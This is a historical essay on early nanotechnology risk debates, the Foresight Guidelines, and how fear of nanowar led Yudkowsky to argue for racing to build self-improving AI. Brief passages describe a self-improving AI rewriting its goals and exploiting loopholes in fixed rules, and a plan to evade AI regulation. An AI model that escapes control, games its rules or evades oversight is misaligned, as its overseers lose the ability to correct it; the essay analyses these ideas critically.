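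Nuclear weapons might not deter an attack. Machines could dig deep shelters for a whole population in days, fill the sky with interceptors and send insect-sized saboteurs to disable missiles. Gubrud concluded that "deterrence will become obsolete".

He also gave reasons to doubt this. Radiation would probably damage early molecular machines badly, and the same factories could produce nuclear warheads by the million, which might bring back a balance of terror. Most scenarios in which one state disarms another assume a large technological lead, and he thought no state was likely to get one. But he argued that fear of a rival getting such a lead would be enough to start the race.

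Gubrud argued that nanotechnology would also weaken an economic restraint on war. If every country could make what it needed from local materials, trade would shrink, and with it a shared interest in peace. Treder later took up the theme in IEET's *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology*. Tom McCarthy's essay on nanotechnology and the world system, which Yudkowsky also listed among the arguments that convinced him, began from the premise of vast new wealth. The Institute for Global Futures Research objected in March 2000 that McCarthy kept writing that nanotechnology "will" do things, when only overwhelming evidence could justify such certainty. The criticism is sound and applies to much of this literature.

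Some of the argument also persuaded people outside the circle. *The nanobot will always get through* quotes a 2006 book on military nanotechnology by the physicist Jürgen Altmann, who warned that almost unlimited cheap weapons would make numerical limits on arms meaningless. Treaties setting such limits had been central to controlling nuclear arsenals.

### From a war to the end of humanity

In his paper, Gubrud warned of a terrible world war, but not of extinction. He thought weapons could be made to hunt people by their DNA, but that they would endanger their makers and be useless against an enemy whose machines fought without people. He came closest to describing extinction when he discussed radiological weapons so powerful that they would poison whole environments to kill machines and, "incidentally, life".

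Yudkowsky was the one who treated extinction as the expected result. In January 1999 he still listed grey goo among the most probable killers, but he was thinking of misuse. He expected researchers at Zyvex or Foresight to publish naively and someone else to use their work. He thought defensive machines might stop malfunctioning assemblers, but that military ones would win "every single time". A year later, in *The Plan to Singularity*, he wrote that nanowar was "far more likely, and far more deadly" than a grey goo outbreak. Bostrom in 2002 and the experts who answered a 2008 survey, among others, ranked the two risks similarly.

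The world had lived with nuclear weapons for half a century, and in March 2000 another member of the Extropians list asked Yudkowsky why mutually assured destruction, the certainty that both sides would perish, wouldn't work again. The year before, Yudkowsky had argued that nanotechnology was far more destructive than nuclear weapons and that states could develop it with less visible preparation. He thought it would also be better suited to a first strike, and that states would gain more from using it. A nuclear power that saw a rival about to get it might, in his view, attack first. In another message in March 2000, he argued that nanoweapons favoured the attacker even more than nuclear weapons did.

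These are reasonable grounds for expecting deterrence to be weaker, but Yudkowsky's conclusion was much stronger. Yudkowsky (2000) told someone trying to prevent nanowar that the task was "hopeless" in the long run and that they should aim for delay at most. In *The Plan to Singularity* he wrote that if nobody intervened, the world would end up "being destroyed by nanotechnological weapons". He didn't think nuclear war would cause extinction, so extinction would have to come from the new weapons themselves. Australia might survive a nuclear war, he wrote, and civilisation would be set back ten to fifty years before facing the same problem again.

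He admitted that he found it difficult "to visualize the specific descent into chaos". He could find no account of the stages the technology would go through, what it could do at each stage or how long the software would take. His most detailed attempt was in *Navigating nano, AI, and uploading (was IA vs AI)*, a message to the list in August 1999. In it, Zyvex builds an assembler, and either the US government confiscates it or Zyvex keeps it secret until it can fight the government and win. If the government gets the assembler, it conquers the world or keeps the secret until it leaks and someone launches a nuclear strike. He wasn't sure how this would play out, but thought it would end "either in a dictatorship or in a nanowar". Of these two outcomes, a dictatorship would be a catastrophe but would leave people alive.

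People can sometimes predict an outcome without knowing the steps that lead to it. For example, anyone can predict that a chess champion will beat a beginner without predicting the moves. But that prediction relies on thousands of earlier games between strong and weak players, and there had never been a war with nanotechnology to base a similar prediction on.

### Everything at once

The war argument depends on machines that can copy themselves in minutes and feed on ordinary materials, finished designs for weapons and shelters, and software to run them all. It also assumes that these would all arrive close together, before rivals, defences or treaties could adjust. That assumption needed the most support of any step in the argument but received the least.

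The sixteen-to-one advantage depends on fast copying. If one side starts copying a time *h* before the other, and each copy takes a time *c*, its advantage is 2 to the power of *h*/*c*. When copying takes fifteen minutes, an hour's head start gives sixteen to one. If copying takes a month, as it might with a crude first generation, an hour's head start gives an advantage of about a tenth of one per cent, and a week's gives about 18%. At that speed, a government that discovered its rival's build-up would have weeks to respond, and a surprise attack would gain little.

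Gubrud wrote that early systems would probably be slower and need special chemicals, more energy and facilities such as vats of fluid. He expected practical systems to be enormously complicated, and nuclear weapons to remain a powerful deterrent until molecular machines were highly refined. This suggests a gradual arrival, at least at first. He thought an early arrival might even be safer, because the world would have longer to get used to self-copying factories. If they arrived late, other technology would be advanced enough to exploit them immediately.

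His worst case was assemblers arriving together with artificial intelligence that could do the work of engineers, because people were the main limit on how fast states could design and produce weapons. He added that such AI might lead to much the same dangers even without assemblers, since a fully automated industry could also expand itself.

Yudkowsky later defended part of the case for speed in *total nano domination*, arguing that nanotechnology could plausibly automate much of its own manufacturing supply chain, so its owners would depend less on the outside economy. That would answer the objection that a new industry has to wait for everyone else's factories. A nanofactory could copy a missile as easily as a spoon, but someone would still have to design the missile and then test it against an enemy who was also designing weapons.

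### How Bill Joy spread the fear

Until 2000 most of this argument took place on mailing lists and at Foresight's conferences. In April that year Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought it to a large audience with an essay in *Wired*. He proposed that humanity "relinquish" dangerous lines of research in biotechnology, computing and nanotechnology.

Joy's main addition was the fear of individuals. Gubrud wrote about states, but Joy feared "a surprising and terrible empowerment of extreme individuals", who would need knowledge rather than the mines and factories that nuclear weapons require. He was hard to dismiss because he was neither an outsider nor an opponent of technology in general. *Why the future needs Bill Joy*, a reply to him, describes its writer's earlier reaction to the same ideas. After finally understanding *Engines of Creation*, the writer was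 depressed for months, convinced that grey goo would be worse than nuclear war.

In *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, Hughes (2007) credits the essay with introducing many watchdog groups to dangers that futurists had discussed for decades. One of them, the ETC Group, called for a moratorium on all nanotechnology research, including work unrelated to assemblers. Howard's *Nanotechnology and Mass Destruction* (2002), published in the journal *Disarmament Diplomacy*, opened with Joy's warning and called for an "inner space treaty".

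Freitas and Merkle answered that giving up the research would make the world more dangerous, because a ban would fail and would mostly slow the responsible groups working on defences. That is a good objection to a partial ban, but it assumes that others would succeed if the responsible groups stopped. This was far from certain, because hardly anyone was doing the experiments.

The public focused on the risk of an accident. *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy*, a law review article, noted that the debate had reached Michael Crichton's 2002 novel *Prey*, whose villains are swarms of tiny machines. Freitas had judged such an accident highly unlikely in 2000, and in 2004 Drexler and Phoenix explained that manufacturers would have no reason to build such machines.

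## What did they do to reduce the danger?

In February 1999, fourteen months before Joy's essay, twelve people spent a weekend in Monterey, California, drafting safety rules for molecular nanotechnology, which did not yet exist. Drexler, Peterson and Merkle were among them. The Foresight Institute ran the workshop with the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, a small research charity whose chairman, Neil Jacobstein, became the main editor of the rules. The group named them the Foresight Guidelines on Molecular Nanotechnology.

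The group was still debating whether the draft was ready to publish widely when Joy's essay came out. It invited Joy to discuss the draft that May, and he suggested requiring developers to carry insurance so that unsafe work would cost them money. Foresight released the first public version on 14 June 2000.

### What the guidelines asked for

The central rule was that artificial replicators "must not be capable of replication in a natural, uncontrolled environment". The version that Foresight Institute published also listed ways to build machines that would obey it:

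- **An artificial diet.** The machine would need a fuel or "vitamin" that does not exist in nature, so one that escaped would starve.
- **Outside control.** The machine would copy itself only while it received a broadcast signal, so its operators could stop it by switching off the transmitter.
- **A fragile blueprint.** A machine that carried its own instructions would keep them encrypted, in such a way that any copying error scrambled the whole text. When a bacterium miscopies its DNA, the result is often a slightly different bacterium that still reproduces, which is how bacteria evolve. A miscopied machine would be junk.
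- **Records and expiry dates.** Replicating systems would leave an audit trail and stop working after a set date.

Freeman Dyson liked the encryption idea best. According to Freitas and Merkle, Dyson wondered whether living cells had evolved something like it to stop viruses from hijacking them. He also thought that the guidelines might be "a bit too cautious" but that people could relax them later.

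These are sensible precautions against an accident. They would do little about war, which most of the circle considered the greater danger, because a government building weapons could leave them out.

The guidelines addressed researchers, companies and governments. Anyone could have the products of molecular nanotechnology unless this threatened global security, but the tools for developing it would go, where possible, only to "responsible actors" who had accepted the guidelines. The drafters wanted those who refused to be at a disadvantage, if possible, in getting patents, technology and access to markets. This gives a voluntary code some force, provided that those who sign it are ahead of those who don't.

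The drafters made the rules voluntary for two reasons. First, they had a precedent. In the 1970s the US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines for recombinant DNA, the splicing of genes from one organism into another, and privately funded laboratories submitted their experiments for review although they didn't have to. Second, the drafters feared bans. They argued that a ban that was 99.99% effective would leave the technology to the 0.01% who ignored it. They endorsed no treaty as a group.

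The argument about bans doesn't fit the conclusion well, because if a few evaders can defeat a nearly perfect ban, they can defeat a voluntary code even more easily. The drafters seem to have seen the voluntary stage as temporary, since they wanted later versions to be specific enough to enforce by law, with surprise inspections and stiff penalties.

### Did anyone use them?

Zyvex was the first company to support the guidelines, but two of its scientists, Merkle and Freitas, had helped write them. Von Ehr wanted funding agencies, "even military ones", to require a pledge of adherence before they paid for advanced work, according to Foresight Institute's *Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology* (2000). In that announcement, Foresight described the full technology as "still decades away" and welcomed the time this left for discussion. That same year, Yudkowsky wrote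 that the deadline looked like 2005.

The guidelines came closest to official use in 2003. Peterson and Kurzweil testified to a House committee that April and then advised on the wording of a nanotechnology bill. The House version called for a study, within six years, of whether safe development needed standards in areas including self-replicating machines, encryption, defensive technologies and the use of nanotechnology to develop artificial intelligence. The final law called for a one-time study of much the same questions, and another of whether "molecular self-assembly" was technically feasible. The committee that did this work held a two-day workshop on responsible development in March 2005, according to the National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006).

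In 2004, Jacobstein rewrote the guidelines as scorecards on which professionals, companies and governments would rate themselves from 0 to 5 on each point. Foresight Institute adopted Drexler and Phoenix's position that manufacturing needs no self-replicating machines, and added a rule against using any. A sunscreen maker could have given itself full marks on that rule, but it could have failed the points on toxicity tests and the inhaling of tiny particles.

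The sixth version of the guidelines went further in this direction and began with the health risks of existing nanoscale materials. Jacobstein (2006), in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, recalled that the original goal had been to get research sponsors to adopt the guidelines, but that openly discussing long-term risks and possible regulation had "made acceptance difficult".

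A simpler explanation is that nobody had a replicator to regulate. Lewis (2009) compared the guidelines with the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on precautions for recombinant DNA. The biologists already had the technique and needed to show that they could use it safely. Self-replicating nanotechnology was a proposal that most scientists doubted, and Lewis thought it was decades away. No work needed in the next decade or so depended on rules about escaping machines. Lewis also quoted the entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt's complaint that nearly half the guidelines dealt with self-replication, although the guidelines described it as unnecessary.

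So the particle rules had something to apply to, and the rules that had brought the group to Monterey did not.

### The weekend of the Singularity

The May 2000 discussion of the guidelines took place in Palo Alto at "Confronting Singularity", one of the Foresight Institute's regular gatherings for its supporters. Foresight's programme, *Spring 2000 Senior Associates Gathering* (2000), lists more than sixty topics, many with speakers still to be confirmed. They include gift economies, private electronic cash and wireless internet in Tonga. Only three are mainly about preventing nanotechnology accidents or attacks.

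Merkle was to lead one of these. According to the notes for it, broadcast control could nearly eliminate the risk of accidental grey goo, but weapons were a much harder problem. Defences would need long preparation and would themselves depend on nanotechnology, so the notes recommended continued research along with some "perhaps not entirely public" analysis. They described the need for countermeasures as "likely a few decades away".

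There were also sessions on AI. Peter Voss, an AI entrepreneur, asked participants to assume that human-level AI would arrive within five to thirty years, by design or by accident. Such a machine could redesign itself and rewrite its own goals, and Voss found it hard to see how people could "contain, control, or outsmart it". Participants were to discuss whether anyone could predict or guide those goals. Josh Hall, a nanotechnology researcher, planned a session on whether machines could have a real sense of right and wrong. Hall thought that fixed laws like those Isaac Asimov gave his fictional robots would fail, because a clever enough machine would find loopholes just as corporations do in tax law.

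Bostrom was scheduled to help run a third session, on both technologies. According to its notes, nanotechnology was expected to supply more than enough computing power for human-level AI and to allow detailed scans of working brains. That left open whether an AI's self-improvement would keep accelerating or slow down. In this account AI depends partly on nanotechnology, but people could work on Voss's and Hall's questions whether or not anyone ever built an assembler.

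### A center built on urgency

Unlike Foresight, the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology could not say that the technology was decades away without undermining the case for its own existence, which depended on the technology arriving early. Treder ran the center from New York as an affiliate of World Care, an international charity, and Phoenix did most of the research from Florida.

Much of their work consisted of writing papers. Phoenix published a design for a primitive nanofactory and a list of thirty recommended studies. A policy paper for the Federation of American Scientists, which Kurzweil Library summarised in 2003, warned of an unstable arms race, terrorism, microscopic surveillance, economic disruption and a black market in nanofactories. It concluded that some kind of international administration would probably be necessary.

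The center opposed a moratorium on research. It wanted developers to move as fast as they safely could, with rules in place before they finished. Its main proposal was to distribute nanofactories widely but build technical restrictions into every one. Drexler later made a similar suggestion to GiveWell, describing a nanofactory designed to make only a limited range of products and no weapons. The idea is that people who can cheaply get a restricted factory have little reason to buy an illegal one or develop their own.

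Treder reported that people almost always liked this idea, though it would be "anything but easy" to carry out. The difficulty comes from the same rapid copying that made nanofactories attractive. Phoenix estimated that a factory able to copy itself in a day could yield a billion factories in a month, so if one owner removed the restrictions and had enough raw material, the restricted factories would soon matter little. The plan also depends on whoever builds the first nanofactory agreeing to it and staying ahead of anyone who doesn't.

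In February 2005 the center gave evidence, by request, to the National Academy of Sciences committee preparing the study that Congress had ordered. The published version, *Developing Molecular Manufacturing* (Phoenix 2005), is mostly about how to build the technology, not how to protect people from it. It sets out three stages: controlled assembly of molecules, systems that can build more such systems, and joining their output into large products.

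The step from the first stage to the second depends on size. A scanning probe microscope weighs about two kilograms and might place ten atoms a second, so it would take more than ten million times the age of the universe to place its own weight in carbon. But a tool ten times smaller in each direction weighs a thousand times less and can move about ten times faster, so it can place its own weight ten thousand times sooner. Shrinking the tool a million times, to 100 nanometres, would cut the time to under two minutes. The scaling is right, but it assumes that a tool that small would work, and building one was the hard part.

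Phoenix told the committee's readers that researchers had "almost" reached the first stage. One example was a DNA machine that Ned Seeman had helped build. Seeman later criticized Treder's timetable.

### Eight futures with the same deadline

The center began its largest project in 2007. It recruited more than fifty people on six continents, who worked for several months by conference call, internet chat and shared documents and produced eight stories about the following fifteen years. According to ScienceBlog's *Scenario Series Depicts Nanotech Revolution*, the plots included pandemics, climate crises and wars.

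Planners write scenarios like these to test a strategy against several futures and keep the parts that hold up in most of them. The method suited a subject this uncertain, but the organisers gave the writers one rule, that nanofactories had to arrive no later than 2022. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's *Nanotechnology Tomorrows* called a fifteen-year timeline "arguably optimistic" but "by no means outrageous", and said the real uncertainty was how the technology would emerge.

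That choice left out what actually happened. At least one story stretched the rule by having engineers give up on factories for a time, but the exercise could not show which policies would still make sense if nothing arrived for decades. A ninth scenario could easily have covered that case, though it would also have raised an awkward question about the center itself.

Treder addressed the question a few months later, in the February 2008 review. The center had started with six positions. Five didn't depend on timing, including that unwise use would be dangerous and that good policy would take careful study. The sixth was that nanofactories might come within a decade. Treder conceded that without it, the other five might be only of academic interest, or not need serious debate for a long time. Treder also believed the center had won the argument over whether nanofactories were possible, but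 this didn't help much, because people who accepted that they were possible could still reasonably leave the issue for later.

Treder's review ended with plans for the next five years, but the center seems to have faded during them. Aging Analytics' *Mike Treder*, a short directory entry, lists Treder as executive director for six years from 2002, suggesting a departure around 2008. Treder also served as managing director of IEET. Phoenix spoke for the center at the *Global Catastrophic Risks Conference*, held by the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research group at Oxford, and still used the title of research director in August 2014. The website was still up in June 2020. The center seems never to have announced its closing, so it has no clear end date.

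### How much money and how many people

Records of the spending are thin. GiveWell collected figures for 2013, several years after the busiest period:

| Organisation | Revenue, 2013 | Assets, 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Foresight Institute | $814,135 | $945,461 |
| Institute for Molecular Manufacturing | $2,194 | $14,028 |
| Center for Responsible Nanotechnology | not available | not available |

GiveWell could not tell how much of Foresight's money went to atomically precise manufacturing rather than other nanotechnology, let alone how much went to its risks. Phoenix estimated in GiveWell's *A conversation with Chris Phoenix on August 20, 2014* (2014) that total spending on the technology was about $1 million a year, assuming that no government was working on it in secret. That estimate includes attempts to build it, so spending on preventing disaster was presumably smaller.

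Staff numbers are no better. The 2007 announcement of the scenarios names three people with titles at the center: Treder, Jamais Cascio, who directed its impacts analysis, and Jessica Margolin, who directed its research communities. Phoenix, the research director, was a fourth. The announcement does not mention salaries. The twelve people at Monterey and the roughly fifty scenario writers give some idea of the circle's reach, but they were contributors rather than staff, and several belonged to both groups or to more than one of the organisations.

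In August 2003 the National Science Foundation announced $1.3 million for a University of South Carolina programme whose topics included self-replication and its risks. The award was larger than Foresight's total revenue in 2013. By 2015, though, people in the field were telling GiveWell that little academic work on the ethics of nanotechnology concerned atomically precise manufacturing.

### What was useful without an early arrival

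Most of the work was useful only if assemblers arrived soon. The replicator rules, the limits on who could have development tools, and the plans for administering nanofactories all governed machines that didn't exist. People can save such documents for later, but they become outdated as the likely designs change. The guidelines needed rewriting within four years, when Drexler and Phoenix dropped free-living replicators from the plan.

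The center's strategic advice also changed over time. Phoenix told GiveWell in 2014 that a loose public community of hobbyists and academics would develop the technology more safely than a secret government programme, because progress would be slower and no country would gain a decisive lead. According to notes of the conversation, this reversed an earlier view. If a government had acted on that earlier view, it might have made the arms race more likely. The delay gave Phoenix time to change course without harm to anyone.

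Some of the work kept its value. Products containing nanoparticles were already on sale, so advice on testing them was useful immediately, although Foresight was a minor contributor compared with regulators and toxicologists. Freitas's limits on how fast grey goo could spread and the 2004 argument that factories need no free-living replicators were more distinctive. These results about physics and design still hold in 2026, and they removed a fear that had distorted the subject. Work on how to guide the goals of a self-improving AI also stayed relevant because it didn't depend on nanofactories.

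Monitoring the field was another option that didn't depend on when the technology would arrive. Most of the people GiveWell interviewed thought that someone following the field closely would be very unlikely to be surprised by dangerous progress, unless a government built the technology in secret. GiveWell suggested that a funder could monitor the field and pay for policy research as the technology came nearer. It doubted that such research would achieve much while scientists still disagreed about whether the technology was possible.

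## How did fear of nanotechnology become a reason to build AI quickly?

The drafters at Monterey hoped to make molecular nanotechnology safe before it arrived. Yudkowsky thought that was hopeless and wanted to build a self-improving AI first. In late 1998 he gave Billy Brown, another member of the Extropians list, his reason: "Primarily to beat the nanotechnologists." Just over a year later, he wrote in *The Plan to Singularity*: "To avoid losing, we need to outrace nanotechnology."

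### Which date could anyone move?

In the plan, Yudkowsky defined failure as any event that destroyed all intelligent life in the Solar System. Success meant that at least one mind greater than human existed and had enough power to prevent such a catastrophe. He didn't believe the world could stay between the two for long. In October 1999 he told the list that nanowar and the creation of superintelligence were "the only two realistic alternatives". Two days later he argued that nobody could suppress either technology forever, because profit and idealism were driving both and each would keep getting easier to build until one person could do it.

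A year earlier Yudkowsky had argued that some generation would have to choose between Singularity and extinction, and asked, "Why push it off, even if we could?" Waiting might let a later generation learn more about making AI safe, but only if humanity survived that long, so his argument depended on how soon extinction was likely.

He forecast nanotechnology for about 2010 and AI for about 2020, so nanotechnological weapons would arrive about ten years before AI unless someone delayed nanotechnology or sped up AI.

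Yudkowsky saw no way to delay nanotechnology. He told Brown that trying to slow it down would only put it in Saddam Hussein's hands instead of Zyvex's. The Foresight Guidelines raised the same worry about bans but concluded that careful people should build nanotechnology under voluntary rules, while Yudkowsky concluded that they should build AI instead.

That left the date of the first superhuman mind. One alternative to AI was uploading, or copying a human mind into a computer, but he put that at 2040 and thought it "basically impossible" to bring forward by thirty years. It would also need molecular machines that could work inside a living brain, and he expected weapons that worked in the open air to come long before those. People whose brains had been altered in childhood might begin to contribute in about 2030, which was also too late.

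AI was software, so it needed programmers and computer time rather than a new kind of laboratory. Eliezer Yudkowsky called its technologies "easy" to invest in and relatively easy to speed up. He therefore set a target of 2010, preferably 2005, which meant bringing AI forward by ten to fifteen years.

### How the plan would save ten years

Yudkowsky doubted that a private project could move that fast. He wanted AI to grow as the World Wide Web had, with a small group writing the core and thousands of companies and volunteers adding to it. The core would be open source, so anyone could use and improve it for free. Its first commercial use would be as a programmer's assistant that found bugs and made software cheaper to write. He put information technology at half of all capital spending in the United States, so he expected companies to pay well for the assistant and to improve the AI as they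 used it.

A non-profit institute would coordinate the work and, at the end, pay for supercomputer time to run the final program. He estimated that the institute would need about $100,000 to start and $300,000 to be sure of lasting three years. At first it would employ one or two developers.

Yudkowsky's plan depended on AI being easy to speed up, and he had little evidence that it was. His main example was Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that could revise its own rules and had done promising work in areas from games to chip design. Yudkowsky thought that matching it would be enough for the first stages. The AI pioneer John McCarthy had joked that the field needed "1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays, and 0.3 Manhattan projects". Yudkowsky hoped that only 0.3 Manhattan projects and one Drexler were still needed, and that he could be the Drexler. Otherwise, he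 relied on his confidence in designs he had not yet built.

By April 2001 he had added a note to the plan calling much of it obsolete. He now believed that a private team could build a seed AI with fewer resources than he had thought, so the industry might be unnecessary and the institute no longer planned to use open-source development. In little more than a year, the part of the plan that was supposed to save ten years had become a fallback, but the institute's purpose had not changed.

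The race also shaped his view of government. He hoped politicians would not interfere, and wrote that his allies should be ready to fight attempts to regulate AI development, or to evade the rules if they passed. In the worst case, the project could move to Australia or China. If each year of delay makes extinction by nanotechnology more likely, regulation that slows AI is dangerous. Someone who thinks AI is the greater danger would conclude that the same regulation reduces risk.

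### The odds he gave in March 1999

The list had argued about the race for months before the plan came out. In a message that a member signing as den Otter answered on 25 March 1999, Yudkowsky gave humanity "no more than a 30% chance of making it, probably less". He listed two pairs of dates:

| | AI | Nanowar |
|---|---|---|
| Most realistic | 2020 | before 2015 |
| Earliest | 2006 | 2003 |

Nanowar came first in both rows. That was why, he wrote, he was not being picky about what kind of Singularity he would accept.

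Den Otter objected that people could escape, perhaps to Mars, and wait out the trouble. He also thought Yudkowsky had ranked the dangers in the wrong order. He called nanotechnology "fairly dumb tech in the hands of fairly dumb people", whereas the Powers, the list's word for superintelligences, would be beyond anyone's understanding. He compared the two as "God vs monkeys with fancy toys", and wanted to delay the Singularity, almost regardless of the consequences, until he could become a Power himself.

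Yudkowsky replied the same day that a Mars colony was impractical. He preferred the risk of a Power to that of "ravenous goo" because a Power might turn out to be benevolent. He also thought that den Otter's wish to become a Power first made no sense. If Powers were hostile by nature, one that had started out as a human would be hostile too, so only the first person to become one would gain anything, and each person's chance of being first was tiny. He concluded that, "almost regardless" of how likely AI was to be hostile, people had a better chance of getting what they wanted if someone built an AI as fast as possible.

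This is a good answer to den Otter's hope of going first, but not to the objection that AI might be the worse danger. "Almost regardless" holds only if people who face nanotechnology without AI have almost no chance, which Yudkowsky believed. In a passage that Brown quoted the next day, he called how the Powers would treat humanity "a fifty-fifty coinflip", and wrote that the chance of good treatment was still ten times larger than that of all other happy outcomes combined.

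Yudkowsky gave other odds for AI at other times. In October 1999 he put the chance of surviving a Singularity between 10% and 60%. In January 2000 den Otter proposed assuming a 50% chance that AI would cause extinction, and Yudkowsky answered, "That's good enough for me!" He was joking, but the answer follows from his premises, since a 50% chance of survival is better than near-certain death.

Yudkowsky also gave little weight to AI's own danger because he half expected a greater mind to be naturally benevolent, which gave him less reason to spend years making it kind. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (2000) recalled a time when he had been sure that "superintelligent meant super-ethical". By the end of 2004 he was calling his old belief in the "inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences a mistake.

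Brown disagreed with him about nanotechnology but still wanted AI soon. He pointed out that even a fairly specialised assembler would have more parts than a space shuttle, so progress would come in small steps and no group would get far ahead. He thought humanity had a very good chance of surviving without early AI, but he also thought that superintelligence would be harmless and that with each year of delay, more people would die before medicine could make them immortal. He remarked that he had reached the same conclusion from "a completely different direction". Many people on the list would therefore have liked the idea of hurrying whatever they thought of nanowar, so their support was poor evidence that the race was real.

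Lyle Burkhead told the list that it was at least as out of touch with reality as the Scientologists. Yudkowsky replied that seeing reality clearly meant accepting all the possibilities. He asked why, if there was obviously a 1% chance of the Earth being destroyed, the chance couldn't be 10%, 70% or 95%. He was right that no law of nature rules out a high probability, but that is no reason to choose 70% over 10%, and the case for the plan depended on the probability being high.

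### Choosing between futures

In an appendix to the plan, Yudkowsky described the method behind these judgements, which he called navigation. A navigator lists the possible futures, decides how good or bad each one is, estimates how each available action would change their probabilities, and takes the action with the highest total value.

He illustrated it with two actions. The first leads to a 30% chance of nanowar and a 50% chance of a Singularity, and the second to 20% and 45%. He didn't attach values to these futures, so the better action depends on how bad nanowar is. Count a Singularity as worth 1, nanowar as worth minus *x*, and any other future as worth 0. Then:

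- The first action is worth 0.50 − 0.30*x*.
- The second action is worth 0.45 − 0.20*x*.

The second action is better when 0.10*x* is greater than 0.05, or when *x* is greater than 0.5. Accepting a chance of a Singularity that is five percentage points lower, in return for a chance of nanowar that is ten points lower, is worthwhile if nanowar is more than half as bad as a Singularity is good. If nanowar is as bad as a Singularity is good, so that *x* is 1, the two actions are worth 0.20 and 0.25.

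Counting "neither" as 0 matters, because the second action leaves a 35% chance of neither and the first only 20%. Yudkowsky thought that a world with neither would eventually end in one or the other. If those worlds split in the same proportions as the rest, the first action ends in a Singularity 62.5% of the time (50 out of 80) and the second 69% of the time (45 out of 65), so the second is still better.

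In this example, the method favours the cautious action, the one that makes a Singularity less likely. The case for speed came from his estimates, especially his dates, rather than from the method itself.

### The race in numbers

A similar calculation shows how much the dates mattered. Yudkowsky never published one, so some of the assumptions here are not his. The calculation assumes that each arrival date follows a bell curve and that neither date affects the other. For nanotechnology, his midpoint was 2012, and his 95% range of 2002 to 2020 implies a standard deviation, a measure of spread, of about 4.5 years. For AI, he gave 2020 without a range. The standard deviation of eight years used here is a guess, but it puts the chance of AI by 2006 at about 4%, which fits his description of 2006 as the most optimistic date.

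The gap from nanotechnology to AI then also follows a bell curve, with a midpoint of eight years (2012 to 2020) and a standard deviation of √(4.5² + 8²), or about 9.2 years. AI comes first only if the gap is negative, and the chance of that is about 19%.

Now suppose that the plan works and moves the midpoint for AI to 2008. AI then comes first with a chance of about 67%. The gain depends heavily on the date for nanotechnology, as the same sum shows for later midpoints:

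| Midpoint for nanotechnology | AI first, without the plan (2020) | AI first, with the plan (2008) | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 19% | 67% | 48 |
| 2020 | 50% | 90% | 40 |
| 2030 | 86% | 99% | 13 |
| 2040 | 98.5% | over 99.9% | about 1 |
| 2080 | almost 100% | almost 100% | none |

If nanotechnology is expected in 2080, AI arrives first without being hurried, so there is no point in hurrying it. A forecast that far ahead should be much less certain, but even with a spread of thirty years, hurrying gains less than two points.

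The assumption that the dates are independent is probably wrong, because faster computers would help both technologies. If the dates have a correlation of 0.5, the 19% and 67% become 12% and 72%, and the plan looks slightly better.

These figures also fit his stated odds. In January 2001 Yudkowsky wrote that humanity's chance of survival was the product of three probabilities: that AI comes first, that a Friendly AI is possible, and that the first group to build an AI makes it Friendly. If his coin flip covers the last two together, the chance of survival is about 33% with the plan and 10% without it. His "no more than a 30% chance" falls between the two.

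### If nanotechnology came first

Yudkowsky was not confident that AI would come first. In December 1999 another list member wrote that the chances of building a seed AI before military nanotechnology seemed "increasingly dismal". Yudkowsky replied that Drexler had too much of a head start, and that he himself was beginning to include evacuation in his schemes. The plan published a few weeks later has several fallbacks, most of which involve designing something in advance so that people could build it as soon as assemblers existed.

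His first priority was a survival station in space. It would have to support people indefinitely, let them grow into a culture of reasonable size, be out of the line of fire, and be built before the weapons were. He wrote that everyone working against the disaster would do what they could for the six billion people then alive, but that saving the species had to come before saving individuals, himself included. He thought that as long as some intelligent life survived, someone would eventually write an AI. He suggested that a first step might be to fund a paper on what such a station would need.

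This was less of a reversal than it looks. In March 1999 he had dismissed den Otter's Mars colony but allowed that a space colony might support itself if it had nanotechnology. The station's builders would therefore need assemblers, and would have to finish before anyone else used assemblers for war. But if an arsenal took only a day to build, as Gubrud thought it might, they would have almost no time to launch a station. The fallback would work best if arsenals took a long time to build, which is also when people would need it least.

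The second fallback was a "brute-force" seed AI, which programmers would design early but not run until molecular machinery had made computers far more powerful. Yudkowsky took as his model Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. By his figures it examined two billion moves a second to Kasparov's two, though its real speed was nearer 200 million. Examining so many moves had made up for its stupidity at chess, and he thought computing power might do the same for an AI that had to redesign itself. He expected powerful computers to be one of the first products of nanotechnology, so the Singularity might come almost as soon as those computers existed. He called the brute-force approach the "single most effective strategy" for dealing with an early arrival of nanotechnology.

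A year later, in a message of January 2001, he gave the same fact as a reason for fear. He warned that nanocomputers would be so powerful that creating AI would take "no subtlety, no knowledge, no wisdom", because anyone who had one could use brute force. Both statements can be true. An early design helps only if its makers get a nanocomputer first and a mind produced by brute force turns out to be friendly. The plan's section on brute force explains how such a mind might become intelligent but not how it would come to care about people.

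All this assumed access to assemblers, so the third fallback was to make sure Zyvex knew who he and his allies were before the breakthrough. An endorsement from Drexler might help too.

The remaining ideas were more desperate:

- Doctors might attach molecular devices to the neurons of a volunteer, in the hope of producing someone clever enough to write the AI or otherwise rescue the situation. Yudkowsky admitted that weapons would probably arrive before medicine this advanced.
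- People might learn to notice their own self-deceptions by watching scans of their brains. A desperate government might then trust them with the technology, though he considered this only a "fringe probability".
- An archive of AI research, perhaps in Australia, might survive a nuclear war and help the survivors win the race the second time.

Some of these plans would have done no harm if assemblers were never built. A paper on space stations, for example, would have cost little and gone unused. But the main plan, to build a superhuman AI in a hurry, could have led to disaster even without nanotechnology.

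### Bostrom's argument from order

The idea that AI should come before nanotechnology soon appeared in a more academic form. In the paper that set out his idea of existential risk, Bostrom (2002) ranked the ways intelligent life might suddenly end, roughly from most to least likely in his estimate. He put deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first and a badly programmed superintelligence fourth, behind nuclear war and the possibility that people live in a computer simulation that someone switches off. He thought it would be misguided to put the overall chance of an existential disaster below 25%.

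Nick Bostrom doubted that bans could stop a technology with large commercial potential, but he thought people could influence how fast different technologies developed, and perhaps in what order. He proposed "differential technological development", holding back dangerous technologies and speeding up useful ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. For nanotechnology, he wanted defences to be developed before many independent powers had the means of attack.

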